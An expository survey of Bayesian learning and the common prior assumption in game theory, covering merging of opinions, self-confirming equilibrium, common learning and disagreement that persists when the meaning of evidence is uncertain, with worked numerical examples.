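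Whether the order of the signals matters is a judgement. When Alice suspected that a source had improved after the fiftieth signal, she did not regard the sequence as symmetric. People who believe they have sampled the same process have therefore already agreed on which past cases are comparable with the next one.

### The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result, which doesn't need symmetry or any particular form of beliefs. Suppose Alice and Bob observe the same endless stream of data, and each starts with probabilities over the possible infinite records. Alice's beliefs are *absolutely continuous* with respect to Bob's if Bob gives positive probability to every event that Alice does. In that case, Alice can be certain that their opinions will merge, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities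 for any future event, including events that depend on the entire future, will tend to zero as the data accumulate. If the condition also holds in the other direction, Bob can be certain of this too.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture with computer simulations, sets out a proof. The main idea is this:

1. Let Z be the probability that Alice originally gave to the record so far, divided by the probability that Bob gave to it. Z starts at 1.
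2. Each new case multiplies Z by Alice's forecast for what happened, divided by Bob's.
3. From Bob's point of view, the expected value of Z after the next case always equals its present value. Positive quantities with this property settle down. Because Alice's beliefs are absolutely continuous with respect to his, she can be certain that Z will settle at a number greater than zero.
4. If their forecasts went on differing noticeably, new cases would go on changing Z. Since Z settles, the forecasts must come together.

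For Alice and Bob, Z always equals 1.5 times Bob's current forecast. After the 100 cases, Z is 1.049, and it will converge to 1.05 if the signal continues to be right 70% of the time.

Beliefs don't converge in the original example, where Alice was certain that the accuracy was 3/4 and Bob that it was 2/3. If 7,000 of 10,000 signals turn out to be right, Bob will have given that record more than 10^16 times the probability that Alice gave it, but neither will have changed their mind about the accuracy. Each of them thinks that every finite record is possible, so no data will ever contradict either of them. But they disagree about infinite records, because Alice is certain that the long-run frequency is 3/4 and Bob is certain that it is not. Absolute continuity has to hold for infinite records too, so it fails here even though Alice and Bob agree about which finite records are possible.

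Merging can also take a long time. In one of QuantEcon's examples, a sceptic starts with a Beta(1, 8) prior for the probability that a coin lands heads, and an optimist starts with Beta(8, 1). The true probability is 0.65. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are within about 0.01 of each other, but their probabilities for some events in the more distant future, such as the long-run frequency exceeding a certain value, still differ by as much as 0.23. QuantEcon also simulated 80 coins with biases drawn from the sceptic's prior. The largest difference averaged 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. Merging was slowest for coins that hardly ever landed heads, which the optimist had thought extremely unlikely.

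The theorem does not apply to the coin with a probability of exactly 0.65, because the sceptic and the optimist both spread their beliefs smoothly and so give probability zero to any exact value, including the true one. Their forecasts for the next toss still approach 0.65, and their opinions still merge with each other, but the proof is different. Neither person's opinion about the infinite future ever merges with that of someone who knows the true probability. Blume and Easley make the same point about coins and stress that absolute continuity is sufficient but not necessary for good forecasting. This is reassuring for a stage-game prior, because a model of the next round needs only the forecast for that round.

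### Freedman's counterexamples

When people give the truth probability zero, there is no general guarantee that sampling will lead them to it, and whether it does depends largely on how many possible outcomes there are. Coins are a favourable case because they have only two outcomes, and a smooth belief about the chance of heads will close in on the true value as the tosses accumulate.

David Freedman showed in the 1960s that when a signal can take infinitely many values, a person can start out open-minded by a reasonable standard, update perfectly, and never learn the signal's true distribution. As Acemoglu and colleagues summarise his result, a person can give positive probability to distributions arbitrarily close to the true one and still end up with forecasts very different from those of someone who knows the true one. "Close" here means giving nearly the same probabilities to any finite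 list of values. Two distributions can be close in this sense but differ greatly over the rare values that remain, and a Bayesian's posterior can be very sensitive to rare values.

QuantEcon cites another example, published by Persi Diaconis and Freedman in 1986, in which people estimate a quantity from measurements whose errors follow an unknown distribution. The posterior may not converge to the true value even when the prior gives weight to it. Blume and Easley explain why such cases are easy to miss. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that a Bayesian's beliefs converge with probability one, but that probability is calculated from the Bayesian's own prior, and the exceptions can be very numerous by other standards.

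These results matter for cases like the distribution of losses in a financial market, where the rare values are the important ones and nobody can list all the possibilities in advance. They don't undermine the forecasts of two people who have counted the right and wrong signals among 100.

### When the others are learning too

So far, the process has not depended on anyone's beliefs about it. But in a game, a player most wants to predict the other players' actions, and those players are revising their beliefs and behaviour at the same time.

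Being Bayesian does very little by itself to bring beliefs together. Blume and Easley prove that almost any pattern of play that avoids plainly bad actions is consistent with all players being Bayesian, given some set of beliefs. Suppose one player thinks that the other has fixed a whole sequence of actions in advance, choosing each as if by a separate toss of the same coin. The first player learns more of the sequence in every round, but the probabilities they assign to the next action never change.

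Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993) added an absolute continuity condition. In its simplest form, each player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that they give positive weight to the actual distribution of play. Players who meet this condition and choose what is best for them given their beliefs will eventually predict play accurately. Their behaviour will also come close to an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by doing something else. Since all the players' forecasts merge with what actually happens, they merge with each other. This learning argument for strategic behaviour covers only the path that play takes, so players may remain wrong about moves that nobody makes.

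Critics have concentrated on the condition, which requires a player to give positive weight to the behaviour of people who are reacting to their own beliefs about that player. Blume and Easley give an example in which one player, knowing his own type, thinks that the other will play "left" half the time in the long run. The condition then requires almost every type of the other player to do so. They conclude that beliefs must be consistent from the outset in a way "not too different from the consistency required by Nash equilibrium", and they are very sceptical that learning will lead to equilibrium in general. They call their version of the requirement the Conditional Harsanyi Hypothesis. The name is apt because the hypothesis replaces identical priors with priors that agree about what is possible, and relies mostly on that agreement to bring beliefs together.

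*Limits to Rational Learning* (Levy, 2015) cites work by Miller and Sanchirico that criticises the condition because it demands too much coordination and because beliefs chosen at random would hardly ever meet it. Levy accepts the condition and shows that the conclusion cannot be made stronger. In his example, four of six players are slightly wrong, in certain rounds, about what a fifth will do. An error of one in a million can lead each of them to choose an action with probability 0.51, instead of 0.50 as in the corresponding equilibrium. The errors shrink fast enough for the players' beliefs to contain a grain of truth, but the departures from equilibrium shrink more slowly, and over an infinite number of rounds they add up to a pattern of play unlike that of any exact equilibrium.

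Treating nearly identical beliefs as identical can be a mistake. The 0.003 gap between Alice's and Bob's forecasts had no practical consequences. But in a game where small differences in belief produce larger differences in behaviour, a modeller who rounds such a gap to zero may predict the wrong long-run behaviour.

### Knowing that the others have learned

The common prior assumption, as Aumann understood it, also requires that the prior be common knowledge. Alice and Bob don't meet this requirement if each has learned the accuracy but neither can count on the fact that the other has learned it too.

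A game in an early draft of *Common Learning*, by Cripps, Ely and colleagues (2006), shows why people's beliefs about each other's beliefs can matter. Two people learn about an unknown state from a stream of signals, and in each period they can choose A, choose B or wait. Each gains 1 if both choose the action that suits the state. A player who acts loses c if the action doesn't suit the state or the partner doesn't choose it too. Choosing A is better than waiting only if the probability that A suits the state *and* the partner also chooses A is at least c / (c + 1), which is 0.9 when c = 9. Being 0.9 sure of the state is therefore not enough if the partner might not choose A. Each player has to be sufficiently sure that the other is sufficiently sure, and so on. An event is *common q-belief* when everyone gives it at least probability q, everyone gives at least probability q to everyone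 doing so, and so on without end. The players commonly learn the state if, for every q below 1, the state eventually becomes common q-belief with a probability of at least q.

If both see the same signals and started from the same prior, each always knows exactly what the other believes, so common learning follows as soon as both learn. Common learning also follows when their signals are independent given the state. Alice eventually becomes nearly certain of the state, and she can infer that Bob, after as many signals, probably has too, because an unusual run of her signals is no evidence that his were unusual.

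The difficult case lies in between. Suppose that in the true state Alice's and Bob's instruments each show 1 half the time and match in four cases out of five. Alice happens to see 1 in 60% of cases. She will then expect Bob to have seen it in

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

of cases, so her unusual luck makes her think that he has been unusually lucky as well. But when she considers what Bob, with 56%, would expect her own figure to be, she gets 53.6%. Each further step brings the figure closer to the 50% that is normal in this state. Cripps, Ely and colleagues (2008), in *Common Learning*, use this shrinkage to prove that players always commonly learn the state if they have finitely many possible signals, provided that each player learns it individually and the signals in different periods are independent. The method resembles Samet's repeated averaging.

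Common learning can fail if either condition on the signals is dropped. A later working-paper version of *Common Learning* includes an example with infinitely many possible signals, where both the shrinkage and common learning fail. *Common Learning with Intertemporal Dependence* gives another, with finitely many possible signals that depend on earlier ones in a very simple way. In cases like these, everyone can learn the truth without it ever coming close to common knowledge.

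These results are also limited as a justification for common priors because they mostly assume one. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that Cripps and colleagues mainly study people who start with a common prior and are certain about what the signals mean, although Cripps and colleagues note that they could extend their results to different priors. When the record of signals is public, weaker assumptions are enough. Suppose it is common knowledge only that Alice and Bob each started with some Beta(a, b) prior with a + b at most 10. After 70 right signals out of 100, it is common knowledge that both forecasts are between 70/110 and 80/110, or about 0.64 and 0.73. After 7,000 out of 10,000, it is common knowledge that both are between 0.699 and 0.701. Neither needs to know the other's primitive prior, but both need to know a limit on how slowly the other's forecast responds to evidence.

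### What people must already share

The learning argument thus starts from a weak form of agreement and reaches a stronger one. Alice and Bob can start with different probabilities for the accuracies, but they must agree about which accuracies are possible, which cases are comparable, and whether a given signal was right. QuantEcon similarly describes the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins as a justification of common forecasts that requires less agreement at the start.

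These weak conditions are reasonable when people are counting right and wrong signals, and a defender of the argument can fairly say that most people with common sense meet them. But their later agreement is no evidence that they started with the same prior, so it doesn't support Harsanyi's doctrine. Someone who thinks rationality permits many priors can accept every result in this literature, as long as rational people are not dogmatic.

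The agreement also covers only what people have observed repeatedly. As Acemoglu and colleagues observe, economists can agree about how often studies of similar policies will report a given estimate without agreeing about what a new policy will do. Even when events recur, there may be so many possible events that people see each one only a few times. The ten sellers, each with high or low costs, have 1,024 possible combinations of costs. Suppose all of them see everyone's costs after each round, and the combinations are about equally common. After 10,000 rounds, each combination will have occurred about ten times. A seller whose primitive prior counts for as much as ten observations of each combination will still give that prior about as much weight as the whole record.

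## What players learn when they see only part of each outcome

The ten sellers could learn, however slowly, how common each combination of costs was because they all saw everyone's costs after each round. Most sellers see less. Suppose a seller sees only a rival's prices, and the rival charges a low price in 30% of rounds. The rival may have low costs 30% of the time and always charge a low price when it does, or have low costs 60% of the time and charge a low price in half of those rounds. Two sellers could study the same prices for years, forecast their frequency perfectly, and still disagree about how often the rival has low costs.

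Dekel and colleagues study which beliefs can persist under this kind of learning. In each round of their repeated game, an independent draw from a fixed distribution, p, gives every player a type and may also determine something no player sees, such as the state of the market. These draws really happen, so Gul's worry about an ex ante stage that never occurred does not arise. The players see their own types, act simultaneously, and then observe part of what happened. They know their own payoffs but not p or one another's strategies, where a strategy assigns an action to each type.

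### Where learning can come to rest

Dekel and colleagues ask where the learning could stop, rather than following it round by round. They use the concept of *self-confirming equilibrium* from Levine and Fudenberg's 1993 paper of that name; Pierpaolo Battigalli had defined a similar concept in 1987. In this equilibrium, each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs fit everything the player observes, though they may be wrong about the rest.

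Write θ_i for player i's type, θ_−i for the rest of chance's move, and a_−i for the other players' actions. The others' actual strategies are σ_−i. Player i has a belief μ_i about chance's move and a conjecture c_i about the others' strategies. The strategies are a self-confirming equilibrium if every player has some belief and conjecture that meet three conditions:

1. μ_i(θ_i) = p(θ_i), so players know how common their own types are.
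2. Every action that type θ_i uses maximises player i's expected payoff, calculated from μ_i(θ_−i | θ_i) and c_i(a_−i | θ_−i).
3. For every possible observation y,

Σ μ_i(θ_−i | θ_i) × c_i(a_−i | θ_−i) = Σ p(θ_−i | θ_i) × σ_−i(a_−i | θ_−i),

where both sums run over the combinations of θ_−i and a_−i that would lead player i to observe y, given i's own type and action.

Condition 3 requires each observation to occur as often as the player expects. It restricts beliefs and conjectures only jointly, so an error in one can offset an error in the other, as in the two accounts of the rival's prices. It also applies only to actions the player takes, so beliefs about the results of an action that nobody tries can be arbitrarily wrong.

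Dekel and colleagues compare these resting points with the Nash equilibrium that Harsanyi defined for players with differing priors. In that equilibrium, each player does what is best given the others' actual strategies. Players whose stage-game priors differ agree about what each type of each player would do but disagree about how common the types are. Dekel and colleagues ask whether learning could leave players in that position.

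### How much the players see

At one extreme, the players see chance's move after every round. Each possible θ_−i then leads to a different observation, so condition 3 makes every player's belief equal to p, and the beliefs are correct and therefore common. At the other extreme, the players see nothing. Condition 3 then allows any beliefs to persist, and nearly any behaviour can persist too. The definition excludes only strategies that do worse than some alternative whatever the others do.

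Dekel and colleagues also find two intermediate cases in which learning leads to the same behaviour as a correct common prior. In the first, players see their own payoffs, and every combination of actions and types gives a different payoff, so a player can work out everyone's actions and types from the payoff. In the second, players see one another's actions and have *private values*, meaning that each player's payoff depends only on the actions and the player's own type. A bidder in an auction for a painting has private values if the painting's worth to her does not depend on what others know about it.

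With private values, to choose well a player needs to forecast only the others' actions, given his or her own type. In a self-confirming equilibrium those forecasts are correct because the player has seen the actions. The choice that looks best to the player is therefore the best one, and the strategies form a Nash equilibrium under the correct prior. But the players may still have wrong beliefs about chance, and those beliefs may differ from player to player. An economist who assumes a common prior here will describe their behaviour correctly even if no player holds that prior.

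### Opposite beliefs about one player

In Dekel and colleagues' second example, chance makes a column player's type L or R with equal probability, and only the column player sees which. The column player chooses l or r and gains 1 by matching the type, so always matches it. Two row players, Row 1 and Row 2, choose at the same time between a safe action, U, and an action D that amounts to a bet on what the column player does:

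| | Column plays l | Column plays r |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 plays U | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Row 1 plays D | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 plays U | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Row 2 plays D | 0 | 1 |

Row 1's stage-game prior assigns type L a probability of 0.9, and Row 2's assigns it 0.1. In the Nash equilibrium with these priors, both know that the column player plays l when the type is L and r when it is R. Row 1 therefore expects l with probability 0.9, and Row 2 expects r with probability 0.9. Each expects a payoff of 0.9 from D and chooses it. No common prior could lead both to choose D, because Row 1 does so only if the probability of type L is at least 3/4, and Row 2 only if it is at most 1/4.

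If they play repeatedly and see the column player's action each time, they will find that l comes up in half the rounds. D then pays only 1/2 on average, so both should switch to U, which pays 3/4. They may switch quickly. If Row 1's initial forecast of 0.9 for l has the weight of ten earlier observations, then after eight rounds in which l comes up four times, the forecast is (9 + 4) / (10 + 8), or about 0.72. That is below 3/4, so D is no longer worth choosing. The same calculation applies to Row 2 and r.

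Row 1 can see the actions and still believe that type L is 90% likely, by supposing that the column player chooses l in only 5/9 of the rounds with type L and never with type R. Row 1 would then expect to see l in 0.9 × 5/9 = 1/2 of all rounds, which is what it observes, though the belief no longer affects what Row 1 does. Someone who knew the column player's payoffs would reject Row 1's explanation, because matching is always better for the column player, and would infer from the actions that the two types are equally common. Self-confirming equilibrium leaves out this kind of inference because, as Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) point out, it requires only that beliefs fit what players observe and so ignores what players know about one another's payoffs.

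The example needs a third player whose type the other two disagree about. Dekel and colleagues argue that differing priors add no new equilibria when there are only two players and values are private. A player's prior about his or her own type doesn't affect that player's choices, so a modeller can replace it with the other player's belief and get a common prior. The proof assumes the two types are independent, and the result fails without that condition. If one player thinks the types usually match and the other thinks they usually differ, both may accept a bet whose outcome depends on their actions. Each acts according to type and expects to gain, which would be impossible under a common prior.

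### Right forecasts from wrong explanations

When payoffs depend on other people's types, players who see only actions can go badly wrong even if they hold the correct prior. In another of Dekel and colleagues' examples (names added), Ann's type is +1 with probability 2/3 and −1 with probability 1/3. She chooses +1 or −1 and earns her action times her type, so she always matches her type. Bob also chooses +1 or −1, without seeing her type, and earns the product of her type, her action and his own. Since her type times her action is always 1, he should choose +1.

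Suppose Ann's type is −1 with probability 1/3 and +1 with probability 2/3, and Bob knows this. His payoff each round is the product of his action, her action and her type, but he sees only the actions. Ann always plays her type, so she plays +1 in two thirds of rounds. Bob could explain this frequency by supposing that she always plays +1 when her type is −1 and tosses a coin when it is +1, since 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Her type times her action would then average −1/3, so he would choose −1 and expect to earn 1/3 a round. He would actually lose 1 every round, and he would never find out because he doesn't see his payoffs, even though he and Ann share the correct prior about her type.

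A shared prior can also be both wrong and stable. Two players each choose A or B. In one state, both earn 1 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. In the other, both earn 1 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Neither player ever sees the state. Suppose the first state occurs in 10% of rounds, but both players think it occurs in 90%, and both always choose A. Each then earns 1 in a tenth of the rounds. If they see only their own payoffs, each can explain this by supposing that the other always chooses B. In that case, choosing A would earn 1 only in the second state, which they believe occurs a tenth of the time, and switching to B would earn nothing. So neither has a reason to switch, and they keep averaging 0.1 a round when they could average 0.9 by making different choices. If they could see each other's actions, each would know that the other chooses A, and this explanation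 would fail.

The information players need to correct their mistakes differs between the two examples. The second pair keep their mistaken beliefs when they see only payoffs, and Bob keeps his when he sees only actions. In both cases, the missing information would contradict the mistaken belief.

### A disagreement that observation leaves alone

Dekel and colleagues looked for a game in which players could keep differing priors and still play the corresponding Nash equilibrium, even if they saw actions and payoffs. They found one with two players and two states, which they call left and right. Both players receive the same payoff:

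| | State is left | State is right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays U, column plays L | 1 | −1 |
| Row plays U, column plays R | 0 | 0 |
| Row plays D, column plays L | 0 | 0 |
| Row plays D, column plays R | −1 | 1 |

The row player is certain that the state is left, and the column player is certain that it is right. If the state is left, U is better than D by 1 whatever the column player does, so the row player chooses U. By the same reasoning about the right state, the column player chooses R. Together they earn zero. Each thinks the other's mistake cancels out the benefit of their own good choice, and earning zero in every further round is consistent with both beliefs.

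The example works only because the two players' choices happen to lead to a row of the table where the payoff is the same in both states. If the payoff differed even slightly between states, and the players saw their payoffs, at least one of them would see evidence that did not fit their beliefs. Each player also has a choice that is best whatever the other does, so neither needs to know anything about the other's strategy. Philip Reny gave Dekel and colleagues a more complicated game that lacks this feature, in which players can still hold different priors despite what they observe. Even there, the result holds only for equilibria in which nobody randomises, because players who mix their actions reach enough combinations to learn the true distribution.

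The disagreement also depends on the players' certainty. Suppose the same state applies in every round, and the row player gives "left" a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. Trying D once would bring an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, but it would reveal the state. If the state were right, the row player could keep choosing D and earn 1 in every later round, as long as the column player stuck to R. If the row player values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, trying D is worthwhile if 0.1 × δ / (1 − δ) is more than 0.8, which means δ is above 8/9. The disagreement therefore lasts only if the players are dogmatic, impatient or unable to see their payoffs.

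### People who never find out

Untried actions limit learning more than coincidences in the payoffs do. For example, a player might choose between Out, which pays nothing, and In, which pays 2 if chance moves L and −1 if it moves R. If the two moves are equally likely, In pays 1/2 a round on average. But a player who thinks R has a probability of more than 2/3 will choose Out, see no payoff from In, and have no reason to change that opinion.

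If many people play this role, with chance moving separately for each, some can go in and learn what In is worth while others stay out forever. Dekel and colleagues call this a heterogeneous self-confirming equilibrium. The players have the same preferences and face the same random process, yet they permanently disagree about it. A single player could not reproduce this mix by going in only some of the time, because anyone who goes in repeatedly learns the odds.

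A player can use experience from one position in another if he thinks it is relevant. Suppose the player's type is sometimes Timid, with the payoffs just described, and sometimes Brave. When he is Brave, In gives him 1 after L and 2 after R, so he always goes in and finds out how often chance moves L. If he thinks chance's move has nothing to do with his type, he will apply what he learned as Brave and go in when he is Timid too. But if he suspects that chance moves R whenever he is Timid, he will stay out when he is Timid, and his experience as Brave will never show him that he is wrong.

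This source of correction disappears if people's types are permanent. People who are always Timid never go in as Brave, so a population may settle into a pattern where the Brave go in, the Timid stay out, and the two groups hold different beliefs about the same process. In the economy, types are often permanent or nearly so. A firm with high costs this year is likely to have high costs next year, and someone who grew up poor will never sample the labour market as someone who grew up rich.

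In many laboratory experiments on games, however, chance draws everyone's types once and the same types apply in every round. Under this design, if values are private and players see one another's actions, learning leads to a Nash equilibrium of the game with those particular types, as if everyone knew them. But the players learn nothing about p, the distribution from which the types came, because they have seen only one draw from it. If chance later drew new types, the players' long experience would give them no reason to agree on the odds. Dekel and colleagues extend the analysis to a chance process that first picks a distribution at random and then draws types from it in every round. Players can then learn about the distribution that chance picked, but not about the others it might have picked.

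In all these cases, people's primitive priors determine which data they collect. Merging of opinions requires a common stream of observations, which people lack when their different initial beliefs lead them to choose different actions.

### What the criticism is aimed at

Dekel and colleagues conclude that learning rarely justifies Nash equilibrium with differing priors. Players can learn one another's strategies only from informative observations, which will usually teach them the distribution of types too. If the observations are poor, differing beliefs about types may well survive, but players may also be wrong about strategies, so many outcomes other than Nash equilibria become possible. For players to learn strategies but still disagree about the distribution of types, the observations must be informative about the first but not the second, and the paper's examples suggest that such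 cases are hard to find. The best case is probably one in which players see actions but not payoffs. Economists had used Nash equilibrium with differing priors in models of social mobility and political debate, and one of them, Spector, had assumed that players see actions but not payoffs. Dekel and colleagues argue that these applications need more justification than they usually get, but do not claim that they are mistaken.

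Dekel and colleagues add an objection that has nothing to do with learning. Suppose chance is replaced by an extra player who is indifferent among all the possible moves and chooses them with the same probabilities as chance did. In a Nash equilibrium, everyone knows this player's strategy, so the disagreement about the odds disappears. It is odd for the equilibrium to depend on whether the source of the types is called "chance" or "a player". Players might instead reach equilibrium by reasoning about the game without playing it, but Dekel and colleagues doubt that people could do the necessary calculations, or agree on one equilibrium when there are several.

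They say that none of this defends the common prior assumption, and they are sympathetic to the idea that "some situations are better modeled without common priors". They object to dropping the common prior while keeping Nash equilibrium as if nothing else had changed. When experience has left people disagreeing about the odds, a modeller should also ask what those people have learned about one another's behaviour.

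### A public record of other people's games

People often face a situation only once but know what happened to others who faced it earlier. Jackson and Kalai (1997), in *Social Learning in Recurring Games*, study a game that successive groups of players play, each with access to a public record of earlier groups. The players do not know the distribution from which chance draws types, so they start with a prior over the possible distributions and update it on the record. Members of a group share a stage-game prior because they have the same prior over distributions and the same record.

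In *Recurring Bullies, Trembling and Learning*, Jackson and Kalai apply this idea to a bully who meets several challengers in sequence. Challengers want to challenge only a bully who will back down, and an ordinary bully would rather back down than fight. Earlier theorists had shown that if the common prior includes even a small chance that the bully enjoys fighting, an ordinary bully may fight the first few challengers to deter the rest. Jackson and Kalai ask whether this behaviour could last if the sequence were repeated with new bullies who were all in fact ordinary.

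They prove that the players' forecasts of what will happen eventually become accurate, but also that the players' prior may still be false. If the challengers think that bullies are probably fighters, when all the actual bullies would back down, nobody challenges. The record then contains no evidence about what bullies do when challenged, so the next group has the same belief. Everyone shares a stage-game prior that is based on the whole public record but is false. It never leads to a wrong forecast, because everyone correctly expects that nobody will challenge.

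One accidental challenge would expose the mistake. Jackson and Kalai therefore assume that every player has at least some small probability of taking each available action by accident. If all the bullies are ordinary, and the initial prior gave this some positive probability, then after enough rounds the challengers always challenge and the bullies always back down, except by accident. If some bullies like fighting, the players learn that instead, and the ordinary bullies can keep exploiting their reputation. In either case, later groups play as though they knew the true distribution. So a modeller who uses a small probability of odd types to explain long-standing behaviour would need to believe that such types actually exist.

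Jackson and Kalai assume that all the players start with the same prior over distributions, but remark that this "is not necessary for the results". If players start with different priors, they may learn at different speeds, so the conclusion holds for all types except a set with very small probability. This makes the result more useful as a defence of common stage-game priors, since it does not have to assume a common prior at a higher level, though it still depends on the slips.

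### Experimenting on purpose

Players may also deliberately try actions that look unpromising, because they care about what they will learn. Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*, give an example that can be read as a story about job applicants. An applicant, either strong or weak, chooses whether to apply, and an employer accepts or rejects anyone who does. A strong applicant gains 2 if accepted and loses 2 if rejected, while a weak one gains 1 or loses 3. The employer wants to accept if the probability that the applicant is strong is above one third. Both types start out thinking rejection slightly more likely than acceptance. If they care only about the present round, they never apply, so they never find out what the employer would do. With one set of starting beliefs, however, applicants who value next round's payoff at 92% or more of this round's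 will experiment. Strong applicants keep trying for longer, the employer notices, and eventually strong applicants apply and get accepted.

Nine years later, in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, Fudenberg and He (2026) proved a general result for large populations whose members meet new opponents each round and are eventually replaced by beginners. As people become more patient and live longer, their behaviour approaches Nash equilibrium. Earlier proofs required lifetimes to grow faster than patience, but theirs holds whichever grows faster. People in the model already know the probabilities of chance moves and are learning how their opponents behave. The result therefore supports the other half of the combination that Dekel and colleagues criticised, the assumption that players know each other's strategies.

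The theorem also restricts people's priors, and Fudenberg and He show that open-mindedness alone would not be enough. They construct a three-player game in which players' priors spread smoothly over all the ways opponents might behave, yet an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium persists however patient the players are and however long they live. Players treat an opponent's behaviour in one situation as evidence about the same opponent's behaviour in another, so what they see makes them less and less willing to try the action that would show them they are wrong.

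What players observe can matter more than how patient they are. *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models* (Clark, Fudenberg and He, 2022) discusses a game in which three players take turns choosing to pass or drop. The first to drop ends the game and gets 1, and the others get nothing. If all three pass, each gets 2. The third player would always pass, so the other two should pass as well. But if people see only the moves that are actually made, the first two players may go on dropping even when they are very patient, because second players get too few turns to make it worthwhile to find out what third players would do. If everyone instead submits a complete plan and sees the others' plans afterwards, the only stable outcome is that everyone passes.

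Levine and Fudenberg's original paper included a theorem stating conditions under which self-confirming equilibria lead to Nash outcomes. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, disproved it with a counterexample and proved an alternative.

### Recent models with unknown type distributions

Tao and Xu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, study players who do not know how common each type is. The players start with different priors and see everyone's type after each round. Tao and Xu prove that play converges to the equilibrium under the true distribution, derive the rate of convergence, and apply the result to price competition. Seeing everyone's type corresponds to the most favourable case in Dekel and colleagues' analysis, where players see chance's move. Tao and Xu also assume that the true distribution belongs to a family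 the players already consider, and that everyone knows everyone else's beliefs and attitudes to risk.

In the early rounds, Tao and Xu's players are in a Nash equilibrium with differing priors, a combination that Dekel and colleagues thought learning could seldom justify. This assumption is less of a problem here because the disagreement is temporary. But it is unclear how the players could know one another's strategies in the first round, before they have played together. The result is therefore more convincing about the long-run outcome than about the learning that leads to it.

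Kalai and Shmaya consider games with many players who do not know the distribution of types, such as producers who do not know how production costs vary across their industry. The players learn to predict what will happen in each period, and the number of periods in which their predictions fail is limited. The limit depends on how much weight their common prior gave to the true distribution. Kalai and Shmaya therefore assume the common prior, and the players learn the distribution that it left uncertain.

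When one player moves first, that player may need to see the other's type to learn well. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, study a leader who commits to a strategy in each round before a follower of unknown type responds. At first, the leader doesn't know how common each type of follower is or what each type wants. The leader's *regret* is how far its total payoff falls short of what the best fixed commitment would have earned. If the leader sees only the follower's action, no method can guarantee that average regret per round will fall to zero. If the leader also sees the follower's type, one method keeps total regret growing roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average does fall to zero.

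Dekel and colleagues' finding that seeing actions is enough when values are private probably does not conflict with this, because their players move simultaneously, so a player's own choice does not change what the others do in that round. Bollini and colleagues' leader has to predict how followers would respond to commitments the leader has not yet made, and a record of past responses may be of little help with that.

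A player can also doubt every explanation they have thought of. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) studies players who treat their beliefs as approximations and guard against their being wrong. More informative feedback still shrinks the set of resting points, as it does for Dekel and colleagues' players. But a Nash equilibrium in which players randomise may no longer be a resting point, because a player who fears that their model is wrong may not want to play their part in it even when the model is right.

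## Learning when the meaning of the evidence is uncertain

In Dekel and colleagues' games, better observation corrected most mistakes. Players who saw chance's move after every round could not stay wrong about how often each move occurred. Acemoglu and colleagues (2016) study two people who see the same endless sequence of signals but never see the state and are unsure how the signals relate to it.

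Suppose Vera and Tom have a sealed crate, which is in state A or state B, and a gauge that shows a or b each time they use it. They watch a series of readings together. Both treat the readings as repeated draws from one process, in which a has some long-run frequency r, but neither knows what that frequency would be in state A or in state B. When they tested bulbs, by contrast, they both knew that duds made up 0.4 of a bad crate and 0.1 of a sound one, and thirty tests brought them close to certainty.

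Each person's prior now consists of π, the initial probability of A, and two densities, f_A and f_B, which describe the person's beliefs about the frequency of a in each state. Acemoglu and colleagues assume *full support*, meaning that both densities are continuous and nowhere zero, so the person rules out no frequency in either state. In what they call the standard model, each person is certain of a single frequency for each state.

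### Where the beliefs settle

Vera's limiting belief follows from Bayes' rule:

1. Suppose that k of the first n signals are a. If a has frequency p, that exact sequence has probability p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k).
2. Vera does not know p, so she averages this probability over all values of p, using f_A as the weights for state A and f_B for state B. Her odds on A are

 π/(1 − π) × ∫ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) f_A(p) dp / ∫ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) f_B(p) dp.

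3. As n grows, p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) becomes negligible except where p is very close to k/n, and k/n approaches r. Only the densities near r still matter, so the ratio of the integrals approaches f_A(r)/f_B(r).
4. Converting the odds into a probability gives her limiting belief in A:

 1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π) × f_B(r)/f_A(r)).

Suppose Vera and Tom both start with π = 1/2, and 60% of readings are a. Vera's density at 0.6 is nine times as high for state A as for state B, so her ratio f_B/f_A is 1/9. Tom's density there is three times as high for state B as for state A, so his ratio is 3. Vera's belief in A approaches 1/(1 + 1/9) = 0.90 and Tom's approaches 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. This disagreement is permanent, because even an endless run of readings would only let them learn r, which they already know, and they have no private information to pool.

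In the standard model, evidence accumulates without limit, as it did with the bulbs, but under full support it does not. For example, someone with π = 1/2 might think high frequencies of a more likely in state A and low ones more likely in state B, with f_A(p) = 2p and f_B(p) = 2(1 − p). This person's belief in A after k a's in n readings is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.583 after 6 a's in 10 readings and 0.600 after 600 in 1,000. If a keeps turning up 60% of the time, the belief will never get much higher.

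### Agreeing on the signals but not on the state

This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on merging opinions. With full support, Vera and Tom give positive probability to the same sets of endless records, so by the theorem their forecasts of future readings merge, and both come to expect the reading *a* 60% of the time. But the theorem covers only opinions about the readings. Their opinions about the state would also have to merge if an endless record revealed the state. Under full support no record does, because every frequency is possible in both states.

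So a modeller could give Vera and Tom a common stage-game prior for the next reading, but not for the state and the reading together. Most applications need the joint prior. In the 2006 version of their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues mention the experts who disagreed about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, despite having access to the same data. These experts wanted to know whether the weapons existed, not how often further news about them would appear, and those who believed the weapons existed presumably took contrary evidence from inspectors as biased.

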